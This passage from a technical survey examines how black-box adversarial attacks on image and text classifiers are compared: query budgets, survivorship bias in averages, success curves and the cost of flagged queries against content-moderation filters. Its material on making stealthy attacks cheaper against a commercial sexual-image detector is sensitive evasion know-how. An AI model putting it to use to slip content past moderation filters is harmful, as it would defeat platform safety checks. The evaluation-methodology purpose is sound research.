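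If two attacks' distance curves cross after *q* queries, one attack gives the tighter bound on Q\* at large distances and the other at small ones. A ranking of models should therefore use the lowest query count that any available attack achieves on each model at the chosen ε. Using only RED-Attack could make a model look robust at small distances because the attack had stalled, and Boundary Attack could do the same at large distances because it had barely started.

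In the ROBIC comparison on EfficientNet, SurFree and RayS had reached their best results by 3,000 queries, but GeoDA and QEBA had still not levelled off at 5,000. Stopping all four attacks at 3,000 would therefore have understated what GeoDA and QEBA could achieve, and the final order of the four could differ even from their order at 5,000.

Based on this comparison, Maho and colleagues chose SurFree as ROBIC's only black-box attack and used it to rate 16 models. This choice keeps the benchmark fast, but they based it on a single EfficientNet, and it is sound for the other models only if SurFree is also the strongest attack on them. The results for discrete DFO and SignHunter show that the ranking of attacks can change from one network to another.

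*Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that Sign-OPT may use several hundred queries to find its first misclassified image, and therefore includes them in Sign-OPT's total. Leaving them out would favour Sign-OPT considerably at a budget of 1,000 queries but hardly at all at 20,000.

*Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) argues that a fair comparison of score-based attacks must consider success rate, distance and query count together. For Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack, which almost always succeed, distance and query count are enough. When an attack does better on one measure and worse on another, its rank depends on which measure the evaluator considers more important.

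The ranking of attacks can also change when they are given equal computing time instead of an equal number of iterations. Suya and colleagues compared transfer attacks against the network DenseNet-201. After 100 iterations, SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM runs nearly twice as fast, and it came out ahead when both had 30 minutes per batch of images.

### Giving older attacks the same surrogate models

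Some apparent advances come from giving the new attack more information than the old one. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the strongest decision-based attack, CISA, and the strongest score-based attack, MCG, both use surrogate models, while Square Attack, the best of the random-search methods, uses none.

Query counts from separate papers can also differ because the attacks were tested on different networks. *Back in Black* (2021), a survey of black-box attacks, compares Square Attack's average of 73 queries with 27 for TREMBA, a method that learns from a surrogate model, but notes that the first figure is for ResNet-50 and the second for the smaller ResNet-34. Square Attack's own average is 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16-BN, so changing the network alone can produce a gap nearly as large.

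Suya and colleagues tested an older attack, Square Attack, with the same four surrogates as a newer one, ODS-RGF. ODS-RGF uses the surrogates' gradients to choose the directions it tests on the target, and it beat Square Attack in its original evaluation. Suya and colleagues added the surrogates to Square Attack in the simplest way they could. Their Hybrid-Square first tries a transfer attack and runs Square Attack only if that fails.

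| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, without using the surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs about half as many queries as plain Square Attack but more than ten times as many as Hybrid-Square. Its claimed advance disappears once both attacks have the same information. Suya and colleagues call this experiment preliminary, and it covers one attack in one setting, so it does not show how many other claims would fail. It is still a serious warning, because the idea behind Hybrid-Square was published before ODS-RGF.

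Most of the reduction in queries probably comes from images on which the transfer attempt succeeds, because Square Attack never has to run on them. If the remaining images each needed Square Attack's usual 2,317 queries, an average of 117 would mean that only about 5% of images remained. The share could be larger if the failed transfer attempts gave Square Attack a better starting point.

A count this low depends heavily on how well the surrogates match the target. Zheng and colleagues measured transfer across all 144 pairs of surrogate and target among 12 networks from four families (ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin). Adversarial examples often transferred within a family, but transfer between families varied widely and did not depend simply on whether the networks were convolutional. None of the 12 networks withstood attacks made with its own weights. Zheng and colleagues conclude that success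 depends more on the match between surrogate and target than on the target alone. In a ranking based on a surrogate-based attack, a model may therefore appear hard to fool simply because it is unlike the surrogates, and different surrogates could reverse the order.

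## Averages, medians, budgets and failed attacks

Most of the query counts compared so far are averages over hundreds of images. If an attack never finds an adversarial example for one of the images, its count for that image is infinite, and so is the average. Researchers therefore have to decide how to handle failures, and their choice can reverse the ranking of two attacks or even of two models.

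### The usual convention

Experimenters normally attack only images that the network classifies correctly, since the others need no attack. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of the attacker's task. Papers typically report the share of attacked images that the attack failed to break within the query budget, and the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks only. *Square Attack* describes a budget of 10,000 queries as standard in the literature, and in 2026 *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* still calls it common practice.

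Leaving out misclassified images is harmless when comparing attacks on one network, but less so when comparing networks. In the 2026 tests, the transformer ViT-B/16 classified 81.1% of ImageNet's validation images correctly and Inception-v3 77.3%, so more images are left out for Inception-v3. Many of these probably lie near its decision boundary, where an attack would have been easy. Leaving them out can therefore make a network look a little harder to attack because it misclassifies more images without an attack.

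### Two attacks on ten images

Suppose two attacks are each run on the same ten images with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A breaks six of them in 100 queries each and fails on the other four. Attack B breaks the same six in 80 queries each and the other four in 5,000 each. B is better on every image, but the usual average counts only successful attacks, so it is 100 queries for A and 2,048 for B.

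| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images broken | 6 | 10 |
| Mean over successes | 100 | 2,048 |
| Median over successes | 100 | 80 |
| Mean over the six images that both broke | 100 | 80 |
| Mean with each failure charged 10,000 | 4,060 | 2,048 |
| Total queries per success | 6,767 | 2,048 |

The mean over successes is misleading because it covers different images for each attack. A's four failures drop out of its average, while B's successes on the same images, which took many queries, stay in. This survivorship bias also makes the mean depend on the query budget. With a budget of 1,000, B would fail on the four hard images too, and its mean would drop from 2,048 to 80 even though it succeeded less often.

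Total queries per success, in the last row, is the natural measure for an attacker who has many images and does not mind which of them work. It also depends on the budget, which this attacker can choose. Stopping attack A after 100 queries on each image would take 1,000 queries in total and produce six successes, or about 167 queries per success instead of 6,767.

### Survivor bias in published results

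*Square Attack* reports ℓ2 tests with a budget of 10,000 queries, in which SimBA failed much more often than Square Attack. The paper therefore also calculates the averages over only the images that SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all broke.

| Network | Attack | Failure rate | Mean over own successes | Mean over images all three broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | SimBA | 35.5% | 651 | 647 |
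| Inception-v3 | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 |
| ResNet-50 | SimBA | 12.7% | 582 | 563 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.7% | 616 | 287 |
| VGG-16-BN | SimBA | 7.9% | 452 | 421 |
| VGG-16-BN | Square Attack | 0.8% | 377 | 217 |

On Inception-v3, SimBA appears to need about 40% fewer queries than Square Attack when each attack is averaged over its own successes, but nearly twice as many when both are averaged over the shared set of images that every attack broke. SimBA's mean barely changes because the other attacks also broke almost every image that SimBA broke. Square Attack's mean falls by two-thirds because the shared set leaves out images that only some of the attacks could break. The failure rates imply that Square Attack averaged between 1,900 and 2,800 queries on its successes outside the shared set.

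The medians are less misleading. On Inception-v3, the median over each attack's own successes was 385 queries for Square Attack and 564 for SimBA, which is the right order. On the shared images, the medians were 181 and 552, so the medians over each attack's own successes still understated the gap.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, give the same caveat about their decision-based attack, DPAttack. Its average query count is sometimes higher than that of Bounce, a rival attack, because it also breaks hard images on which Bounce fails. Even the median can mislead when success rates differ widely. With a budget of 1,000 queries, one version of Bounce had a median of 8 and DPAttack had a median of 44, but that version of Bounce broke only 22% of the images, while DPAttack broke 95.5%. The Bounce version's median over all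 the attacked images would be above 1,000.

The same bias can also reverse the robustness ranking of two models, which is a more serious problem for judging robustness. Liu and colleagues also ran RayS against an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained WideResNet, using 200 ImageNet images and a budget of 1,000 queries. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Network | Images broken | Mean over successes | Median over successes | Mean with each failure charged 1,000 |
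|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 89.5% | 312 | 226 | 384 |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 44.5% | 189 | 91 | 639 |

Assuming that ε was the same in both tests, the defended network withstood RayS on more than half of the images, compared with about a tenth for the undefended network. Yet the mean and median query counts of successful attacks are both lower for the defended network. The defence made the attack fail on most of the moderately hard images, which removed them from the averages and left the images it protected least. Anyone who used these averages to measure robustness would conclude that adversarial training had made the network easier to attack.

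### Averaging over shared images

Averaging only over images that every attack broke is an old remedy. The tests of Bandits reported a separate average for images that NES had broken, and *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) adopted the same measure. On CIFAR-10, its attack used 33% fewer queries than Bandits by the ordinary average and 53% fewer on the images that NES had broken.

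This is a fair way to compare speed on easy images, but it doesn't measure speed on hard ones. In the ten-image example, it reduces the difference between A and B to 20 queries and leaves out the four extra images that B broke. The weakest attack largely determines which images count. Adding another weak attack would shrink the shared set and change every attack's average, so the figure of 352 for Square Attack applies only to the comparison among those three attacks. Results from another paper are comparable with it only if they use the same images.

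Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, largely avoid the problem. They attack text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms, and measure how much of the text each attack changes within a fixed query budget. All the decision-based attacks use the same random procedure to find a first misclassified text, so they share one success rate and presumably break much the same texts. Two attacks that use confidence scores work differently. With 50 queries per text on short film reviews, one of them, Textbugger, changed 10.2% of the words on average, compared with 14.0% for LBA, but it succeeded on only 33% of the texts, compared with 91%. Guo and colleagues exclude an attack from the comparison of quality if its success rate is more than 20 percentage points below the others. This rule removes the worst cases, but the cutoff is arbitrary, and an attack that trails by 19 points still benefits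 from an easier sample.

### Charging failures the full budget

Another remedy is to keep every image in the average and count each failure as a success on the last permitted query. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its main measure for an attack that paints thin rectangles over 1% or 2% of an image. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports averages both with and without failures. Once failures were included, its attack, SWITCH, had lower averages than a version without the switching step because SWITCH succeeded more often.

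For the Inception-v3 results in *Square Attack*, this method gives a mean of about 1,730 queries for Square Attack and 3,970 for SimBA, which corrects the misleading order. But SimBA's mean mainly reflects its failure rate, because the 35.5% of images on which it failed contribute 3,550 of the 3,970 queries, and its successful attacks contribute only 420.

If each failure is counted as using the full query budget, the mean depends on the budget the experimenter chose. In the ten-image example, attack A's mean is 460 with a budget of 1,000, 4,060 with 10,000 and 40,060 with 100,000. Attack B's mean is 448 with the smallest budget and 2,048 with the other two. B therefore looks almost the same as A with the smallest budget, about twice as efficient with the middle one and about 20 times as efficient with the largest. The mean is also only a lower bound on the average number of queries needed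 to break every image, because an attack that fails after 10,000 queries might have succeeded on the next one or might never succeed.

The median over all attacked images has neither problem as long as the attack breaks more than half of them. It is the number of queries per image within which the attack breaks half of the images, and it stays the same whether a failure counts as 10,000 or as infinity. If fewer than half of the attacks succeed, the median is more than the budget. The SWITCH paper records it as 10,000 in such cases, which a reader could mistake for a measurement. But the median ignores the harder half of the images. If attack B needed 9,000 queries instead of 5,000 on its four difficult images, its median would still be 80.

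### Success curves and the area under them

All these averages summarize the success curve *S*(*q*), the share of all attacked images that an attack has broken within *q* queries. Its value at the query budget is the success rate, and the query count at which it reaches 50% is the median over all images.

The mean with failures charged the full budget can also be read off the curve. An attack that breaks image *i* after *Q*ᵢ queries leaves it unbroken after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *Q*ᵢ − 1 queries. With a budget of *B*, the charge for the image is therefore the number of values of *q* from 0 to *B* − 1 at which it is still unbroken. Averaging over the images gives

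mean charge = Σ (1 − *S*(*q*)), summed over *q* from 0 to *B* − 1.

The mean charge is the area above the success curve. The area under the curve is *B* minus the mean charge, so the two measures always rank attacks in the same order. In the ten-image example, the area under the curve is 59.4% of the maximum for attack A and 79.5% for attack B. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) reports this area along with means over successes and over all images, and warns that the mean over successes "gives a false sense" of attacks that seldom succeed.

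The area therefore also depends on the budget, and it gives little weight to the first few hundred queries. With a budget of 10,000, an attack that breaks every image in 10 queries covers 99.9% of the area, and one that needs 100 covers 99%. That tenfold difference in queries could matter a great deal to an attacker whom a service might block. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* reduces the problem by setting its budget at 2,000, on the grounds that 10,000 is a huge number in practice. The abbreviation AUC (area under the curve) can also mislead. *CGBA* (2023) uses it for the area under a decision-based attack's curve of median distance against queries, where lower is better.

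The formula also gives a way to check published averages. If an experimenter continues the same runs from 5,000 queries to 10,000, each image the attack still has not broken at 10,000 adds exactly 5,000 to the total, and each image broken in between adds less. The mean query count, with failures counted at the full budget, must therefore rise by at least 5,000 times the failure rate at 10,000 queries and at most 5,000 times the failure rate at 5,000.

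Gupta and colleagues report results at both budgets for TPA, a rival attack. On ResNet-50 with 1% of the image covered, TPA succeeded 38% of the time with a budget of 5,000 queries and 51% with 10,000. The mean query count includes each failed attack at the full budget. If the same runs had continued to the larger budget, this mean should have risen by between 2,450 and 3,100. It rose by only 2,186, from 3,519 to 5,705, so the two results cannot come from the same runs stopped at two points. TPA may have run separately for each budget, or its search may depend on the budget, as Square Attack's schedule does.

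When each budget is tested in a separate run, the success rate can fall as the budget grows. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the same version of Bounce succeeded on 25.5% of images with a budget of 500 queries and 22.0% with 1,000. The difference is seven images out of 200, which could easily be chance. A curve from a single set of runs cannot fall, because every image counted as a success at one budget is also counted at all larger budgets.

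A success curve still does not show which images an attack broke. If two attacks each break 60% of a sample, together they may break anywhere from 60% to all of it, and their success rates are the same in either case. Separate curves therefore cannot be used to find the lowest query count for each image across attacks, which is the best available bound on Q\*.

### When runs stop at different points

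A success curve is simple to draw if every run has the same budget. But runs sometimes stop early for other reasons, such as a spending limit or a service going offline, and an experimenter may want to combine results from different budgets. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial before it ends. Their standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which *Survival Analysis with Adversarial Regularization* (2023) describes as a common way to estimate a population's survival curve without assuming a particular shape. To draw one for attacks, an experimenter needs to know how many queries each run made and whether it had succeeded by then.

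The estimated share of images still unbroken after *q* queries is

Û(*q*) = the product of (1 − *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ) over all counts *q*ⱼ ≤ *q* at which at least one attack succeeded,

where *d*ⱼ is the number of images broken at exactly *q*ⱼ queries and *n*ⱼ is the number of runs still going just before that point. A stopped run counts in *n*ⱼ for as long as it lasted and then drops out.

Suppose an experimenter attacks five images with a budget of 1,000 queries each and five others with a budget of 10,000. The attack breaks two images in the first group, after 200 and 600 queries, and three in the second, after 300, 800 and 4,000. The first four successes lower the estimated share of unbroken images from 1 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and then 0.6. At 1,000 queries, three runs stop without success, leaving three. When one of those succeeds at 4,000 queries, the estimate falls by a third to 0.4, so the estimated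 success rate within 10,000 queries is 60%. Counting the three short runs as failures would give 50%, and leaving them out would give 71%.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated to how close they were to succeeding. It overestimates the success rate if the experimenter abandons attacks that are making no progress. Runs that end because the target detected the attack need a separate label, since the attacker cannot simply resume them. The method also cannot estimate the success rate beyond the largest budget. If some images have no adversarial example within ε, the curve levels off below 100%, but a curve that is flat at 10,000 queries may still rise later. When every run has the same budget, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is just 1 − *S*(*q*), so the method is worth using only when unsuccessful runs stop at different query counts. It appears to be uncommon in work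 on black-box attacks, where most experiments have a fixed budget.

### What recent papers report

The old convention remains common, often with a success curve beside it. On CIFAR-10, *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* attacks all 9,498 test images that its ResNet-18 classifies correctly. RIBA averaged 107 queries and Square Attack 147, and both succeeded on every image, so no failures biased the comparison. The paper also plots their success rates at smaller query budgets, and RIBA's was higher at every one.

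*ADBA* (2024) gives mean and median queries for six decision-based attacks on six networks. Its curves also show success rates within 1,000 queries, which were about 90% for both versions of ADBA, about 80% for RayS and under 30% for the other three attacks. Liu and colleagues list the success rate, mean and median at thirteen budgets from 5 to 5,000 queries. Gupta and colleagues report statistics for successful attacks alone in a supplement. Guo and colleagues set a separate budget for each collection of texts, from 50 queries for short film reviews to 1,000 for long ones, based on the average number of queries that Textfooler, an established score-based attack, needed.

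Papers often report results for decision-based attacks in a different format from score-based ones. Zheng and colleagues plot success against queries for score-based attacks but distance against queries for decision-based attacks, which makes the two kinds hard to compare. *CGBA* reports both the median distance at a given query budget and the success rate at a given budget and distance, but only the success rate can be plotted as a curve of success against queries.

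Success rates from different papers may not measure the same thing. *Back in Black* records whether each paper's definition of success requires a wrong label, whether it limits queries and whether it limits the size of the change. It gives untargeted success rates on Inception-v3 of 92.2% for Square Attack and 100% for another attack, ZO-ADMM, but warns against comparing these figures alone because the papers define success differently.

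Suya and colleagues criticise evaluations for relying only on success rates and query counts and ignoring how success varies between examples. A histogram of query counts, like the one in the SWITCH paper, can show this variation.

### Figures that would make two studies comparable

A reader who wants to compare two studies needs at least the following:

- the attack's goal, the norm and ε, and whether the target returned scores or only labels;
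- the number of images attacked, how the researchers chose them, and the network's accuracy before the attack;
- the budget, the number of runs per image, and whether the attack's settings depend on the budget;
- the success rate over all attacked images at fixed numbers of queries, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000;
- the median over all attacked images, or a statement that it exceeds the budget.

The success rates at fixed numbers of queries are the most useful of these. Mean query counts are not comparable between a study with a budget of 2,000 queries and one with a budget of 10,000, but success rates at 100 and 1,000 queries are, if neither attack adapts its search to the budget. Readers need the number of images to judge how much of a difference could be due to chance. A success rate of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point with 1,000 images and two with 200.

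With little extra work, researchers could also publish the query count for each image, along with the image's identifier and whether the attack succeeded. Readers could then calculate any of the averages above. Where two studies attacked the same images on the same network, readers could take the lower count for each image as the tighter bound on Q\*.

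## What counts as one query and what it costs

Two attacks with identical published success curves on the same photographs can still differ greatly in difficulty and risk. A query can return a single label or a thousand scores. It can go unnoticed or get the attacker's account suspended. The attack may also rely on millions of earlier queries that the published count leaves out.

### What one answer reveals

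Brendel and colleagues distinguished score-based from decision-based attacks. Suya and colleagues added a middle case, in which the model returns the scores of only the *k* most likely labels. For the cat photograph, one label out of 1,000 carries at most log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, while 1,000 scores stored as 32-bit numbers could carry up to 32,000 bits. Attacks use much less of this information. An untargeted decision-based attack uses at most one bit of each answer, which is whether the label is still "tabby cat".

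Suya and colleagues consider the middle case the most likely one for commercial services. Clarifai, which sells image recognition, returns scores for at most 200 labels. Yet only one of the 164 attacks in the survey, a version of NES by Ilyas and colleagues, was explicitly designed for this setting. Ilyas and colleagues also ran separate tests on a model that returns the top label with its score and a model that returns the top label alone, two cases that are easy to confuse.

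In an untargeted attack, the correct label stays on top until the attack succeeds, so the attacker can always see its score. Suya and colleagues therefore say that most attacks designed for full scores work unchanged. One exception is Square Attack, whose margin loss also needs the runner-up's score. Without that score, the attacker would have to use a less effective loss such as cross-entropy.

A targeted attack is harder to adapt. "Fire engine" is not the top label for the original cat photograph, so a model that returns only the top score gives the attacker no "fire engine" score to improve. The NES version instead starts from a picture of a fire engine and moves it towards the cat while "fire engine" remains the top label. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack in the same way. It performed poorly at first because NES's fixed rule for when to reduce the change did not suit it, so they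 replaced the rule with one that adjusts during the attack.

Suya and colleagues put the success rate with 10,000 queries at 20% for the best label-only attack, more than 30% for their own top-score attack, and nearly 100% for attacks that use full scores. The same number of queries can therefore give very different success rates, depending on what the model returns. Their top-score attack, a rebuilt Square Attack, beat NES but mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only the label. An attacker who sees the top score can run either SignFlip or the rebuilt Square Attack, so the best known bound for that setting comes from whichever needs fewer queries.

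Researchers sometimes discard information too. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of sexual images that grades each picture from 1 to 5. They reduced the grades to a yes-or-no answer by treating 4 and 5 as forbidden and the rest as allowed. An attack that used all five grades might have needed fewer queries.

### The price of a flagged query

Someone who uploads pictures to a social network pays very little for each ordinary one. A picture that the network's filter classifies as forbidden can lead to a suspension. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore split the cost of an attack into two parts:

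cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flag.

Every query has a base cost c₀, which covers things like bandwidth and rate limits, and a flagged query costs an additional c_flag. Whether a query is flagged depends only on the classifier's output, so a harmless photograph counts as flagged if the filter wrongly rejects it, while a successful adversarial example never does. The formula doesn't account for services that search a customer's whole query history for signs of an attack.

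Most ImageNet photographs contain nothing that a filter would forbid, so in their standard ImageNet test Debenedetti and colleagues counted a query as flagged whenever ResNet-50 returned the photograph's original label. These are the median counts for untargeted attacks:

| Norm and median distance | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 10 | Opt Attack | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
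| ℓ2, 10 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| ℓ2, 10 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| ℓ2, 10 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

A larger share of RayS's queries are flagged, but it makes about one eleventh as many queries as HopSkipJumpAttack in total and about one seventh as many flagged ones, so it is more efficient however heavily flags are weighted. The ℓ2 attacks also rank in the same order by either count, though Boundary Attack's lead over Opt Attack shrinks from a factor of 2.1 in total queries to 1.3 in flagged queries. For these attacks, the total query count gives the right ranking even though it ignores flags.

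Almost every query in a score-based attack is flagged. Square Attack starts from the original photograph and stops at the first wrong label, so every query except the last returns the original label and is flagged. On ResNet-50 it averages 73 queries, 72 of them flagged. However, Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that a security filter would reveal its scores.

### Where the cheaper attack changes

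Suppose attack A makes fewer queries in total and attack B makes fewer flagged ones. Let *r* = c_flag/c₀ be the flag charge as a multiple of the base price. Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even point

*r* = (total of B − total of A) / (flagged queries of A − flagged queries of B).

Above this value, B is cheaper. Debenedetti and colleagues built "stealthy" versions of several attacks, which make more queries in total but have fewer of them flagged. The break-even values in the table are calculated from the counts. The counts for the stealthy versions on ResNet-50 are approximate because they are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

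| Target | A: total / flagged | B: total / flagged | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | RayS: 328 / 244 | Stealthy RayS: 390 / 103 | 0.4 |
| Commercial detector, ℓ∞ | RayS: 225 / 172 | Stealthy RayS: 311 / 79 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | Opt Attack: 9,731 / 4,975 | Stealthy Opt: 1.67 million / 686 | 390 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | HopSkipJumpAttack: 1,752 / 953 | Stealthy HopSkipJumpAttack: 1.13 million / 611 | 3,300 |
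| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | HopSkipJumpAttack: 1,752 / 953 | Stealthy Opt: 1.67 million / 686 | 6,300 |

The stealthy version of RayS is worthwhile even if a flag costs less than an ordinary query. For the ℓ2 attacks, a flag must cost hundreds or thousands of times as much as an ordinary query. This ratio, *r*, also depends on the attacker's alternative. Stealthy Opt looks worthwhile from *r* = 390 if the alternative is the original Opt Attack, but only from *r* = 6,300 if the attacker could use HopSkipJumpAttack instead.

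With two prices, the minimum query count Q\* becomes a minimum cost, the lowest value of Q_total + *r* · Q_flagged that any attack can achieve. The best attack can then change with *r*. Another version of RayS in the same paper made about 215 queries on ResNet-50, of which 138 were flagged. It is the cheapest of the three ℓ∞ versions when *r* is below about 5, and the version with 103 flagged queries is cheapest above that. The original RayS is never the cheapest. Trying to reduce flagged queries also lowered the best total in this test from 328 to about 215, which suggests that nobody had brought RayS close to its own lowest query count, let alone the lowest that any attack on the network could achieve.

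Debenedetti and colleagues estimated *r* from published moderation rules. Meta allowed up to 1,000 photographs in an album and restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guess means five to ten. They conclude that a flagged query costs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. The stealthy ℓ2 attacks break even with HopSkipJumpAttack at values of *r* within this range, so it is unclear whether they would save anything in practice.

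### Pricing both kinds of query

An attacker who counts only flagged queries ignores the resources that unflagged queries use. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that a million unflagged posts on X, formerly Twitter, would use up the daily limits of about 400 accounts, while 100 flagged posts would use up only ten accounts. They take these proportions from the stealthy version of HopSkipJumpAttack. Debenedetti and colleagues report ratios that imply about 1,900 unflagged queries per flagged one instead of 10,000, which would reduce the 400 accounts to about 77. The objection still holds, because the unflagged queries would still use up more accounts than the flagged ones.

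This example implies a much lower ratio than the earlier estimate. If an account allows 2,400 posts a day for *D* days and *V* violations in total, one flag uses up as much of the account as 2,400 · *D*/*V* ordinary posts. One day and ten violations give a ratio of 240. Three days and five violations give 1,440. With ten violations, the ratio reaches 3,300 only if the attacker can wait about two weeks. How much of the account a flag uses up therefore depends on the attacker's deadline as well as the platform's rules.

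Salmani and colleagues assign an unflagged query a cost of 1 and a flagged query a cost of *c*\*, so that *c*\* = 1 + *r*. Ordinary attacks implicitly assume *c*\* = 1, and the stealthy ones assume it is infinite. Their framework takes *c*\* as an input and adapts existing attacks to it. The table shows median ℓ2 distances on one of the networks tested, with the original and adapted attacks allowed the same total cost.

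| *c*\* | Total cost allowed | HopSkipJumpAttack, original | Adapted | CGBA, original | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 | 2.22 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 23.72 | 12.28 | 9.97 | 6.23 |

The adaptation hardly matters when flagged queries count twice as much as other queries, but it roughly halves HopSkipJumpAttack's distance when they count 100 or 1,000 times as much. When only flagged queries count, all four adapted attacks in the paper beat the stealthy version of HopSkipJumpAttack by a wide margin. The flagged count is thus an upper bound, like the total, and researchers lowered it within two years of proposing the measure.

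The ranking of the original attacks also changes with the cost of a flagged query, *c*\*. HopSkipJumpAttack reaches a smaller median distance than SurFree at *c*\* = 2 (2.24 against 4.09) but a larger one at *c*\* = 1,000 (23.72 against 17.49). Much of this change is probably due to the number of queries the attacks can make. If half of the queries are flagged, the allowed cost covers about 6,700 queries at *c*\* = 2 but only 500 at *c*\* = 1,000, and SurFree was already ahead of HopSkipJumpAttack at 500 queries in tests where every query cost the same.

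### Images in 8-bit steps

A count also assumes that the target can receive the query. Real services expect 8-bit images, so the attacker has to round each colour value to a multiple of 1/255.

With HopSkipJumpAttack's published settings, this rounding would make the gradient estimate almost worthless. At an ℓ2 distance of 10 from the cat photograph, each probe has a length of 10/150,528, which changes a typical colour value by less than two ten-millionths. One 8-bit step is more than 20,000 times larger, so rounding would erase the change to nearly all the colour values.

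RayS takes larger steps, so it still worked against the commercial detector with a coarser distance search. At a distance of 8/255, the search can distinguish about 31 distances between the current image and the original photograph with the original tolerance of 0.001, but only eight in the 8-bit version. A new direction therefore helps the 8-bit version only if it shortens the distance by at least an eighth.

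The query counts do not show this effect. RayS reached a median distance of 32/255 on the commercial detector, four times its distance on ResNet-50. It took 225 queries on the detector and 328 on ResNet-50, so the counts alone make the detector look easier to fool. Rounding may not fully explain the larger distance, since the detector may also be more robust than ResNet-50. Running RayS on ResNet-50 with 8-bit images would help separate the two effects.

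### Costs outside the count

**Surrogate models.** *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) uses local models, called surrogates, to find better starting points, and this works whatever kind of answer the target returns. Hybrid-Square, a simple version of the idea, has a low query count, but that count leaves out the work of training four surrogates. An attacker can skip this work if suitable models are available to download, but otherwise it may be the largest part of the attack.

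An attacker without a suitable surrogate can train one on the target's answers, but this takes setup queries. Suya and colleagues cite DisGUIDE, a method for copying models, which needs at least 4 million queries for networks trained on CIFAR-10. If an attacker uses *S* setup queries and then *q* queries on each of *n* images, the average per image is *q* + *S*/*n*. Saving 2,200 queries per image, as Hybrid-Square did compared with Square Attack, would offset 4 million setup queries only after about 1,800 images. The two figures come from different image collections, so this indicates only the scale. Some setup queries would also be flagged, since the attacker needs forbidden examples to train a useful copy.

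**Local computation.** BayesOpt, a decision-based attack, fits a statistical model to all previous answers before choosing each query, which takes more time and memory as the answers accumulate. When Suya and colleagues gave BayesOpt and RayS the same small number of queries against Inception-v3, BayesOpt broke more images. When they compared the attacks by local running time instead, RayS broke far more. An attacker who runs the target on their own hardware, where queries are free, would probably choose RayS.

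**Elapsed time and parallel queries.** Debenedetti and colleagues needed between 12 hours and more than three days to run one attack on 500 images with a single graphics card, or about a minute and a half per image for the fastest attacks and more than eight minutes for the slowest. On a remote service, the time also depends on how many queries can be sent at once. HopSkipJumpAttack's probes within a batch are independent, so they can be sent together, but each step of a binary search has to wait for the previous answer. Ten iterations on the cat photograph take about 2,500 queries but fewer than 300 rounds of waiting. If each round takes a tenth of a second, the attack finishes in under 30 seconds, compared with about four minutes if the queries are sent one at a time. RayS and Square Attack gain much less from parallel queries because each proposal depends on the result of the previous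 one.

Batching also makes the query count ambiguous. Debenedetti and colleagues ran some of their searches in batches of 100 images to save computing time, but counted only the queries that an attacker sending one image at a time would have made. This count is reasonable for comparing attacks, but it is smaller than the number of images the model processed.

### Choosing a unit

The two versions of RayS on the commercial detector show how much the unit matters. The fees and times in the table are based on Google Cloud's price and rate limit for Product Search, which may differ from the detector's.

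| Unit | Question it answers | RayS | Stealthy RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | How efficient is the search if all queries cost the same? | 225 | 311 |
| Flagged queries | How many sanctions does the attacker risk? | 172 | 79 |
| Accounts, at seven flags each | How many identities does the attacker use up? | 25 | 12 |
| Fees | What does a paying customer spend? | $1.01 | $1.40 |
| Time at the rate limit | How long must the attacker wait? | 7.5 seconds | 10.4 seconds |
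| Bits, at most | How much can the answers have revealed? | 177 | 254 |

RayS takes fewer queries, less money and less time than its stealthy version, but the stealthy version triggers fewer flags and uses fewer accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the account figures by assuming that an account is used up after seven violations. Under Meta's rules, seven violations led only to a one-day restriction, so an attacker willing to wait might need fewer accounts.

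Bits need more explanation. If a share *p* of the queries is flagged, a yes-or-no answer carries on average at most

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

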